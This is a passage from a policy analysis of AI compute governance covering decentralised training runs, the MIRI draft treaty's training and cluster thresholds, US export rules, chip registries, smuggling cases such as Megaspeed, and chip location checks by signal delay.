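Some work after the main training run is easier to spread across scattered machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Separate machines can produce these attempts while exchanging little data, and their copies of the model can be a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Independent tests suggested that the finished model was somewhat worse than the original. Kryś and colleagues note that the cause may be general flaws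 in this kind of training rather than the use of scattered machines.

### How far training over the internet can scale

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that slow connections would probably not limit these runs soon. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques, and Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression alone might allow a run with 64 times as much compute. Developers have not yet tried all the techniques together, so the actual gain may be smaller.

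Finding enough chips is the harder problem. The largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest centralised ones, such as Grok 4's. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

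Epoch AI thinks decentralised training runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It estimates their limits from two older networks. Folding@home at its peak speed could in theory have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run. The world's Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these cases, Epoch AI infers that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, enough for three to six more years of growth at the recent rate.

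The upper figure seems high. Bitcoin miners bought their machines because mining paid, and no decentralised AI project has yet shown that it can pay contributors on that scale. Growth may also have slowed. Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience, and Pluralis-8B, which came later, used much less than either. These three runs are too few to establish a trend, but they don't show another year of 20-fold growth.

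Decentralised training runs are much closer to legal compute thresholds than to the frontier. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 21 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and a decentralised run would pass it even under Epoch AI's lower estimate. Regulators could therefore face the first such run above a legal threshold while decentralised developers are still far behind the leading companies.

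### What regulators would lose

A decentralised training run could be large in total even if no single site were big enough for regulators to notice. So far this has not mattered, because the developers wanted publicity. Pluralis showed the number, status and rough location of its machines on a public website throughout its training run.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI study, estimates that a developer who wanted to avoid attention could exceed present training thresholds with hardware below every proposed registration limit, though at a higher cost than centralised training. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the scales at which anyone has tested the methods. Rahman proposes measures including chip registries and a limit on memory as well as speed. A related worry is compute structuring, in which a customer splits a workload among cloud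 providers so that each part stays below a threshold.

Stopping a run could also become harder. Some proposals for dealing with dangerous AI assume that a government can order somebody to shut down a model's training or use. Kryś and colleagues note that the need for big clusters gives the government a point of control even with open-weight models. A network in which equal machines coordinate among themselves might have no such point of control, during training or afterwards. If one machine disappeared, the others would reorganise and continue. People who build these networks have recognised this "no off-switch" problem but have not solved it.

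The existing networks can be shut down through the central services they depend on. In the Pluralis run, a central service checked each machine before admitting it and issued a pass that soon expired, so the company could remove a machine by not renewing its pass. Pluralis also ran the only machines that held the first and last parts of the model. An order to Pluralis would have stopped the run. Covenant-72B depended on a validator, a program that scored each participant's updates and chose which to use, and on storage from Cloudflare, an internet company. A regulator could have approached the validator's operator or Cloudflare.

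Developers have good reasons to keep these central services, which make a run more reliable and protect it against sabotage. But Avraham and colleagues write that anyone who only wants to train a model can do without them, and Pluralis has published its code. A regulator who relies on the operator therefore depends on a design choice that a later project could change.

Stopping a run also does not remove models that already exist. Covenant AI published its model under an open licence, and those copies cannot be recalled. Pluralis instead wants models that exist only in pieces across a network, so that no participant ever holds a complete copy. People could not spread such a model as a download, but they also could not hand it to an inspector or delete it. Pluralis-8B did not really test this, because the company had machines at every stage and regularly saved the parameters, so it could presumably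 have assembled the whole model.

Decentralised training could eventually spread capabilities that large developers keep to themselves. It adds little now, because anyone can download open-weight models far better than Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised training by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime.

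### Why chips and large companies still matter

Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but it does not reduce the number needed and, on the evidence so far, increases it. The Pluralis run got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as an ordinary cluster, so it needed about 1.6 times as much hardware for the same speed. Kryś and colleagues conclude that export controls and other limits on the supply of chips remain useful. This is a good answer to the claim that the new methods make hardware controls pointless, but a weaker defence of rules that depend on finding large buildings.

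Large companies can also use any distributed training method that works. Google DeepMind invented DiLoCo and continues to develop it, and a company with its own data centres and private fibre can apply the same ideas with better chips and faster links. Small developers are therefore unlikely to overtake the leaders this way, but that does little to reduce dangers that depend only on a model reaching a fixed level of skill.

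Decentralised training could also be beneficial by letting models learn from data that its owners would hesitate to give to an AI company. Kryś and colleagues mention private conversations, car data and security-camera footage. A model could learn from such data where it is stored, without the owner sending it to a central organisation or across a border. Neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B tested this, since both learned mostly from public web text.

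The other benefit is political. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) argues that only the largest technology firms can now afford to train large language models from scratch, and presents shared training as a way to let others take part. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap models under collective ownership could protect people and countries from depending on a few companies. There is some demand for taking part in shared training. Computers at 612 internet addresses tried to join the Pluralis run, and 404 of those addresses never got in, mostly because the company had capped contributors at 60.

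## Thresholds, counting rules and graded duties

A threshold consists of a number and a rule for what to count towards it. Most public argument is about the number, but the counting rule often determines who has to comply. For example, a rule that adds up the chips working on one model covers a volunteer network, while a rule that adds up the chips in one building does not.

### What to count, and over what unit

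A company might own 48 H100s, half bought in each of two years, with twelve in each of its four offices. A limit of sixteen H100s per site would exempt every office, while the same limit per owner would cover the company, which owns three times that number. If the limit applied to linked sites, as in the US remote-access rule, the result would depend on how the offices are connected. A limit on yearly purchases would count only 24 chips.

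A duty can also attach to each chip. US export rules cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about 30% of an H100's, according to the National Law Review. The rules apply regardless of how many chips are in an order. A chip's specification sheet shows whether it is covered, but manufacturers can design chips that fall just below the threshold. In 2023, to close loopholes, BIS replaced its test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips with one based on performance density, which is roughly a chip's speed relative to its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Some chips below the new threshold still required prior notification.

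Each quantity also measures something different. Speed determines how long a training run takes, and memory determines how large a model the hardware can hold. FLOP per run is the most informative measure of the finished model, but usually only the developer knows the total. An outsider can check purchases against invoices, but invoices don't show what the buyer already owned.

A fixed hardware threshold also covers more people as chips get cheaper. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, it would fall from sixteen H100s to less than one within three years. Such frequent changes would burden owners, because equipment that was exempt when they bought it could be regulated a year later.

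MIRI's draft treaty leaves threshold adjustments to officials. The head of its technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

### The draft treaty's limits on training

MIRI describes the numbers in its draft treaty as best guesses. The draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans those above 10²⁴ FLOP. It separately bans post-training, which is further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect counts as post-training.

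The lower ban deals with models that are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them could be downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that states cannot stop people from using these models, but think states can stop people from changing them substantially.

In practice, the post-training ban leaves a lot of room. A model with 70 billion parameters could learn from about 240 billion more tokens before reaching it:

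10²³ ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 240 billion.

Monitoring would begin at a tenth of that, or 24 billion tokens. The ban would therefore cover companies that rebuild a public model on a large scale, but not hobbyists who adapt one. It would also not cover someone who removes a model's safeguards, if that takes only a little training.

The draft's definitions close some loopholes. Reinforcement learning counts as training, and so do large searches for good settings, which a developer might otherwise describe as preparation. Developers must count the operations they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Without that rule, a developer who used faster 8-bit arithmetic could claim that each operation counted for only half.

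All four decentralised runs in the earlier table, from INTELLECT-1 to Pluralis-8B, used between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the treaty, each would have needed approval. The developer must submit all the training code, give officials supervised access to all the data and use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from both the US and China must be at the training facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. Inspectors could not do this for a volunteer network because it has no facility to visit.

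An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, was easier on applicants. The draft, which accompanied a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, allowed a run to go ahead if the international agency had not responded within thirty days, unless the agency extended the deadline. Whether silence means approval or refusal matters most when officials have too many applications. Treating it as approval lets risky runs through, while treating it as refusal delays harmless projects.

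Under both versions, officials could authorise larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions might help developers of specialised models that need little compute but still more than 10²² FLOP.

### Which clusters the draft treaty covers

The treaty's hardware limit applies to a "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The owner of a cluster with more than sixteen H100-equivalents of computing speed must keep it in a declared and monitored facility. A 2026 amendment added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in sixteen H100s.

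| Clause | Catches | Spares |
|---|---|---|
| More than 16 H100-equivalents of speed | Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building | Two such servers, which come to exactly sixteen |
| More than 1,280 GB of memory | 41 gaming cards with 32 GB each in one building | 40 such cards, if they are also below the speed limit |
| Same location | Servers in one building that share no network | The same servers at separate addresses |
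| More than 25 Gbit/s between machines | Separate sites with data-centre links | Two homes with ordinary broadband |
| "Networked to perform workloads together" | A volunteer training network with slow links | Separate sites that do unrelated work |

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. At that speed, two sites could exchange a 40-gigabyte update in about 13 seconds, so the clause covers sites that train in nearly the ordinary way. Only the last clause, which applies at any link speed, covers the low-communication methods that Covenant-72B and similar runs used.

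The bandwidth figure is harder to apply than it looks because it is a sum. A home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second is far below the limit, but 417 of them add up to 25 gigabits per second. The drafters presumably don't mean to treat every neighbourhood as a cluster, so they would have to specify in the final text which connections count.

The memory limit targets distributed training. Where each site has to hold the whole model, the site's memory limits the model's size. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, several times what running the finished model takes. At that rate, a site with 1,280 gigabytes could train a model of at most 80 billion parameters. Under a speed limit alone, someone could fill a site with slower chips that had plenty of memory and train a larger model. But methods that give each machine only a few layers of the model, like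 those of Pluralis, weaken the memory limit too.

The amendment also covers more ordinary hardware. MIRI's *Summary* puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the speed limit alone would allow roughly 48 to 160 gaming computers in one building. If each has a 16-gigabyte graphics card, the memory limit would allow at most 80. Read literally, the definition could make a large gaming café a covered cluster, even if nobody there had ever trained a model. The draft defines AI chips as those designed mainly for AI but adds that other hardware may count if people can effectively repurpose it. It leaves the exact boundary to a still unwritten annex.

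The treaty would in effect ban volunteer networks large enough to count as covered clusters, as the Pluralis pool would have at about 40 H100s. A covered cluster must be in a declared facility, which is impossible for machines in hundreds of homes. The ban fits the rest of the treaty, which also restricts research into decentralised training, but it doesn't settle whom a government should hold responsible. A contributor can see their own card's speed but may not know how large the network has become.

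### Is sixteen H100s too low?

The limit would affect serious research as well as secret projects. According to MIRI's own summary, sixteen H100s is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. If such a laboratory bought one more server, it would have to declare its machines and accept monitoring, and it might have to move them.

The other objection is that governments could not enforce a limit as low as sixteen chips. Scher and colleagues largely concede the difficulty, calling the limit "likely to be challenging". They think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

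Their main reply is that if the hardware limit were much higher, anyone with a cluster below it could complete a banned training run quickly and without supervision. They assume that the owner uses 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit on an H100, and achieves half the chip's top speed. These assumptions are more favourable to the owner than those behind the five-year estimate given earlier. Sixteen H100s would then take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred would take less than four months, and a thousand would take about twelve days.

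They also argue that the burden would be modest, since very few individuals own sixteen H100s. Laboratories that had to move their chips into a larger data centre could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The comparison with cloud customers is fair for many projects, but less so for a hospital or company that bought its own machines to keep its data private.

Whether sixteen is too low therefore depends mostly on whether 10²⁴ FLOP is the right place for a ban. If regulators want unmonitored hardware to need at least two years for a prohibited run, the hardware limit follows from the training limit:

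hardware limit = 16 × (training limit ÷ 10²⁴).

A government worried only about runs above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could exempt clusters of up to 160 H100s. At California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could exempt clusters of up to 1,600. MIRI's limit is hard to justify unless a government shares its fear of extinction. The drafters say the limit might have to fall to eight H100s, the level that the book accompanying the earlier draft treated as clearly safe.

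### Small orders in US export policy

The United States has tried to write graded rules for much larger quantities. Its first attempt was the small-order allowance in the now repealed AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let each customer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without an individual licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $53 million at MIRI's 2025 price. A "small" order could be more than a hundred times the size of the largest unmonitored cluster in MIRI's treaty. An official notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, describes such quantities as well below what the most advanced models require.

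The allowance worked as follows:

1. Before the first shipment, the customer signed a statement that it had not used up its yearly allowance and would not pass the chips to prohibited users.
2. The exporter sent BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping.
3. If a shipment reached 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s, the exporter had to tell BIS beforehand.
4. The customer had to tell BIS when it reached the yearly limit.

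BIS added together purchases from all exporters by companies with the same ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply its allowance by using several suppliers or subsidiaries. But each exporter knew only about its own shipments, so the accuracy of the running total depended heavily on the customer's honesty. The rule also excluded sales through distributors and customers located or headquartered in China and certain other countries.

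A yearly limit also lets a company build up a large stock. A company that used its full allowance for three years would have more than 5,000 H100s without applying for a licence. This may be acceptable if the aim is to slow the growth of foreign clusters, but it would be a serious gap in a treaty that capped what each owner may hold.

Above the allowance, the rule became stricter in steps. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports a quota of 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 high-end chips, which a government could double by giving the United States certain assurances. Approved data-centre operators had their own quotas, which did not count against the country's, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

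According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so the allowance was never tested in practice.

A second attempt was even shorter-lived. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* describes a three-tier rule that the Commerce Department drafted in early 2026. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, very roughly 2,500 H100-equivalents, would have qualified for quick approval. Buyers of more would have needed permission before applying for a licence, and would have had to disclose how they used their equipment and admit American inspectors. For orders of about 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government would also have had to give security assurances, and the operator would have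 had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS submitted the draft for White House review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. BIS had submitted it as a final rule, although an official later told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early draft.

Under the 2025 allowance, a small buyer signed a form and BIS didn't have to make a decision. The 2026 draft would still have required officials to approve each small order, only faster. Quick approval gives the government a chance to refuse, but it takes staff time for every order, including the harmless ones.

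### From exemption to individual licence

Regulators have options between ignoring small users and licensing them. The table lists five, starting with the lightest.

| Duty | What the user does | What the regulator does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing, apart from checking that the exemption applies | Nothing, and receives no information | Training below 10²² FLOP under MIRI's treaty |
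| Notification | Reports a purchase or training run, and sometimes waits | Reads reports in time to object | US exception for certain chips sold to China |
| Registration | Declares who they are and what they hold, and updates the entry | Keeps the record and checks some entries | The treaty's register of clusters |
| General licence | Meets published conditions and keeps proof | Writes the conditions once and audits | The 2025 low-volume allowance |
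| Individual licence | Applies, discloses details and waits for a decision | Judges every application | Large chip exports under the 2026 draft |

Real rules often mix these duties. The low-volume allowance was a general licence, but it also required notification of large shipments. Small changes to a duty can also matter. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes how BIS divided one export exception for chips not used in data centres. Exporters selling to China still had to notify BIS and wait 25 days, while those selling to less sensitive countries no longer had to give notice but still needed a written purchase order.

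Notification suits events, such as a large purchase or the start of a training run, while registration suits equipment that an owner keeps for years. A register takes more upkeep, because owners move and sell their machines. MIRI's treaty would require governments to list each covered cluster's location, chips and network links, with serial numbers where available, and to update the list every 90 days. They would also have to announce transfers at least 14 days ahead. A company with a compliance department could supply this information easily, but a laboratory run by two professors might struggle.

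Individual licences can be very demanding. Under a January 2026 rule from BIS, the applicant must show that its customer will screen remote users, and must list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment. These conditions are proportionate for an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but for an order of sixteen chips the paperwork could cost more than the hardware.

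### How a lower threshold multiplies the work

The number of regulated clusters can rise much faster than the threshold falls. As an illustration, assume that the number of clusters larger than *s* H100-equivalents is inversely proportional to *s*:

*N*(*s*) = *C* ÷ *s*,

where *C* is a constant. Lowering the threshold from 760 H100-equivalents, about the level in the US remote-access rule, to the sixteen in MIRI's treaty would multiply the number of regulated clusters by

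760 ÷ 16 = 47.5, or about 48.

Lowering the threshold would increase the number of regulated clusters far more than the amount of regulated compute. If the largest cluster has 700,000 H100s, like the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, the formula gives about 920 clusters above the higher threshold and 44,000 above the lower one. The extra 43,000 clusters together would hold little more than half as much compute as the first 920.

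The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. The multiplier would be 7 if the number of clusters instead fell with the square root of *s*, and about 330 if it fell as *s* to the power of 1.5.

Epoch AI's ownership figures allow a rough check of the 1 ÷ *s* pattern. Suppose CoreWeave, with 852,000 H100-equivalents, was the world's sixth-largest owner at the end of 2025. If the number of owners followed the pattern from that size down to sixteen, CoreWeave and all smaller owners would have held about 56 million H100-equivalents, but they actually held about 5.8 million. The pattern is therefore too steep for owners over the whole range, though it could still be right between sixteen and 760. A proper test would need counts of clusters by size rather than owners, since one company may have hundreds of sites.

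The same figures set a ceiling on the number of small clusters. Owners outside China and the largest American companies held about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. If all that compute had been in clusters just above the sixteen-chip limit, there would have been about 210,000 clusters. The true number must be lower because large cloud companies own much of this hardware. However, the estimate leaves out gaming cards.

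Graded duties can keep such numbers manageable. Suppose an individual licence takes officials 40 hours a year and a registration takes one. Licensing all 44,000 clusters in the example would occupy about 1,000 full-time staff. Licensing only the 920 largest and registering the rest would occupy about 46. The hours are invented, but the gap would remain large unless registration took nearly as long as licensing. Neither staffing figure includes finding owners who fail to register.

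## Registering, locating and limiting chips

Officials can apply a threshold only to chips they know about. They could record nearly every data-centre chip at the factory, but the record would become less reliable each time a chip changed hands or moved.

### From factory to scrap

A chip registry is an official record of who holds which AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global registry, backed by a chain of custody that documents every handover. A useful entry would give the chip's serial number, model, owner and address. If the law regulates clusters, the entry would also list the other chips connected to that chip. Five events in a chip's life would create or change an entry.

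| Event | Who could report it | What the report would add | Why it might be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer, factory, assembler | Serial number, speed, memory | Few gaps, since there are few factories |
| First sale | Designer, server maker, distributor | Buyer and delivery address | A middleman may hide the real customer |
| Resale | Seller or buyer | New owner | Private sales involve no company that keeps records |
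| Relocation | Owner | New address | Often only the owner knows |
| Scrapping | Owner or recycler | Proof of destruction | Someone may repair a chip listed as dead |

MIRI's draft treaty deals with all five. Monitoring would start at the factories that make the memory and logic chips, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. The treaty's technical body would have to approve every later transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, and nobody could sell its parts without permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

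Chips sold before the registry existed are harder to record. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not from their share of the total. Sales are growing so quickly that this share could soon be small. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would make up only about 6% of the stock three years later. The argument still seems right for small clusters, since sixteen H100s can train the same model however many chips other people own.

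Authorities could find many of the chips already sold through several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. These records identify the first buyer, so they would work well for universities, which tend to keep their machines until they are obsolete, but badly for chips that have passed through two or three resellers.

Consumer cards are the hardest chips to track in a registry. Shops usually don't record which customer bought which serial number, and owners later resell the cards to strangers. Each card also supplies only a small part of a cluster's computing power. If a typical card is a tenth as fast as an H100, a registry would need 160 correct and current entries to describe one cluster at the draft treaty's limit.

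Under the draft treaty, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but would not register chips outside clusters. Scher and colleagues expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once officials have catalogued the clusters. This is optimistic, because owners could lawfully keep up to sixteen H100-equivalents at each unregistered site. Leaving these chips unregistered does spare home users. A university laboratory could probably comply with a registry of data-centre chips by taking an annual inventory and filing a form whenever it bought or sold a server.

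### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Under the treaty, registration alone would not be enough, because today's chips lack a secure mechanism for verifying remotely how they are being used. Every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents would therefore have to be housed at a site that inspectors can visit, if possible within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work.

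Scher and colleagues propose to start with the largest clusters:

1. On the first day, officials begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which mostly stay where they are.
2. By day 10, they have located all clusters above 1,000.
3. By day 100, they have located all clusters above 100. Owners of clusters below 1,000 move their chips to secured sites.
4. By the end of the second year, they have found the clusters between 16 and 100.

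This order deals with most of the compute quickly, since the largest sites hold most of it. The small clusters take almost all the time, but the treaty's articles give governments only 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. A government that followed the two-year plan would therefore be in breach for about 20 months. The drafters acknowledge that a slow start would also give plenty of warning to owners who wanted to hide their chips.

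The drafters rate each search method by cluster size. At sixteen chips, they consider satellites and electricity monitoring useless, and inspections and sales records only somewhat useful. They have more hope for mandatory reporting, investigations of the black market, and payments to owners who come forward. A government could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity at the monitored site. In the United States, it could also take private property for public use if it paid compensation. The drafters do not plan to ever register single chips.

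A university department that had to send its servers elsewhere might have to wait until someone builds enough space for them. Scher and colleagues hope better hardware will make the move unnecessary. They think two to five years of development could produce chips that inspectors can monitor in any location.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

US export controls are the best available test of how well a government can track AI chips. The results are poor, although the number of chips smuggled is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they cite no source for the range. At the price they use, about $31,000 a chip, those chips would be worth $3 billion to $31 billion. One million H100s would roughly double the compute that Chinese companies officially held at the end of 2025.

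Court cases and trade records support smaller estimates of chip smuggling. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), US prosecutors allege that one intermediary in the region bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They also allege that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. At the same rough price, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100s. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

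Researchers who rely on documents find even less. C4ADS, a non-profit, traced only $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia processors through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Some were AD102 processors, which Nvidia also uses in top gaming cards. The sponsor of a US bill to reward whistleblowers cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Together these figures make the bottom of the 100,000-to-1-million range believable but offer little support for the top.

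The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation into the company. According to the investigation, Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors, and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips. C4ADS links it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Both figures cover purchases and don't show how much of the hardware reached China.

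MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. On 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the visit, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names foreign parties whose purchases of US technology need a licence.

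The US government's joint statement on the case announced no criminal charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said his company counted all its chips there. Even if his count is right, Chinese companies may have rented the chips, which an inventory can't reveal. Investigators have spent about two years on a single company with a known address and a famous supplier. They could not give that much attention to thousands of owners with sixteen chips each.

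BIS employs fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. At times, three or four agents were guarding the Commerce Secretary. In July 2026, the head of BIS told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). The bureau has asked for nearly 290 more agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, but Congress sets its budget.

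In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS made 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 took place before shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chips. At that rate, BIS would need about 24 years to visit each of the 44,000 clusters in the earlier illustration once, even if it checked nothing else.

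### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use, the number of graphics processors they import, and their operators, locations and largest customers. By then 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects were running, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Johari also said that some tenants had imported processors into rented space and later re-exported them.

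The government has since narrowed the plan. Data centres will have to declare only processors subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The ministry drafting the data-centre bill expects to present it to Parliament in 2027. An analyst told the newspaper that landlords who provide only the building and power may know little about the machines' end users.

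Electricity figures could expose a site that imported thousands of chips but used almost no power, but they can't give an accurate count of the chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000 watts, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out, and neither necessarily uses its full rating. The rest of the server and the cooling also use power. At a 50-megawatt site, a 5% error is 2.5 megawatts, enough to run nearly 2,000 H100s in their servers, so a missing group of sixteen would be far too small to notice.

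The minister has not said whether operators must report serial numbers or admit inspectors. Without serial numbers, officials could not tell whether a chip found abroad had ever been in Malaysia. The Megaspeed case shows how much officials depend on documents. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November Johari had no plans to investigate the company's Malaysian unit. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that an investigation was under way within a week, but that Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and would need shipping documents before it could act.

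Countries that can't show where their chips are may lose access to new ones. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 listed Malaysia and four other countries as having a high risk of diversion. Nvidia then told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). Local operators had 90 days to get a US licence but no instructions on how to apply, while subsidiaries of American companies were exempt. A reliable national registry might let the US government treat honest small operators differently from suspicious ones.

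### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help to prove its own location by answering a message. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal carried by fibre can't travel faster than that. If a server sends a message and gets the answer after *t* milliseconds, the signal has made the journey twice, so the chip's distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres.

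A round trip of 10 milliseconds over cables puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Radio and laser signals sent through the air can travel at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the server's operator cannot rule them out, the limit rises to about 1,500 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer than the limit because indirect cables and slow equipment add time. Added delay can make a chip seem further away than it is, but cannot make it seem nearer. The server must also verify that the reply came from the right chip, which requires the chip to hold a secret key that nobody can copy.

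Timing a chip's replies to a server is accurate enough to show which side of some borders the chip is on. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in China. The method works less well in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, because a reply would have to arrive in under 2 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China.

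Signal delay is almost useless for counting the chips in a building. To place a chip within one kilometre, a server would need a reply from it within a hundredth of a millisecond, which ordinary network equipment can't deliver. A government could use signal delay to learn that an H100 was still in Malaysia, but not whether it was in a building with fifteen others or fifty.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already collects data from a program that customers install on their servers, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia could estimate a chip's country from reply times. The software cannot switch a chip off. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that the service would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it.

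Nvidia has since made the service compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia has announced no penalties for refusing. If all 100,000 were B200s, they would amount to about 1% of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

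Owners can add the software to some chips they already have. It works on the H100's generation and the two that followed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), but only chips from the two newer generations can prove cryptographically that they are genuine. A university could install it at little cost if it were willing to send Nvidia data about its machines. The service is for data-centre chips, so it doesn't cover gaming cards.

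### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require something similar by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps reveal illegal diversion. A House of Representatives committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it was not yet law on that date.

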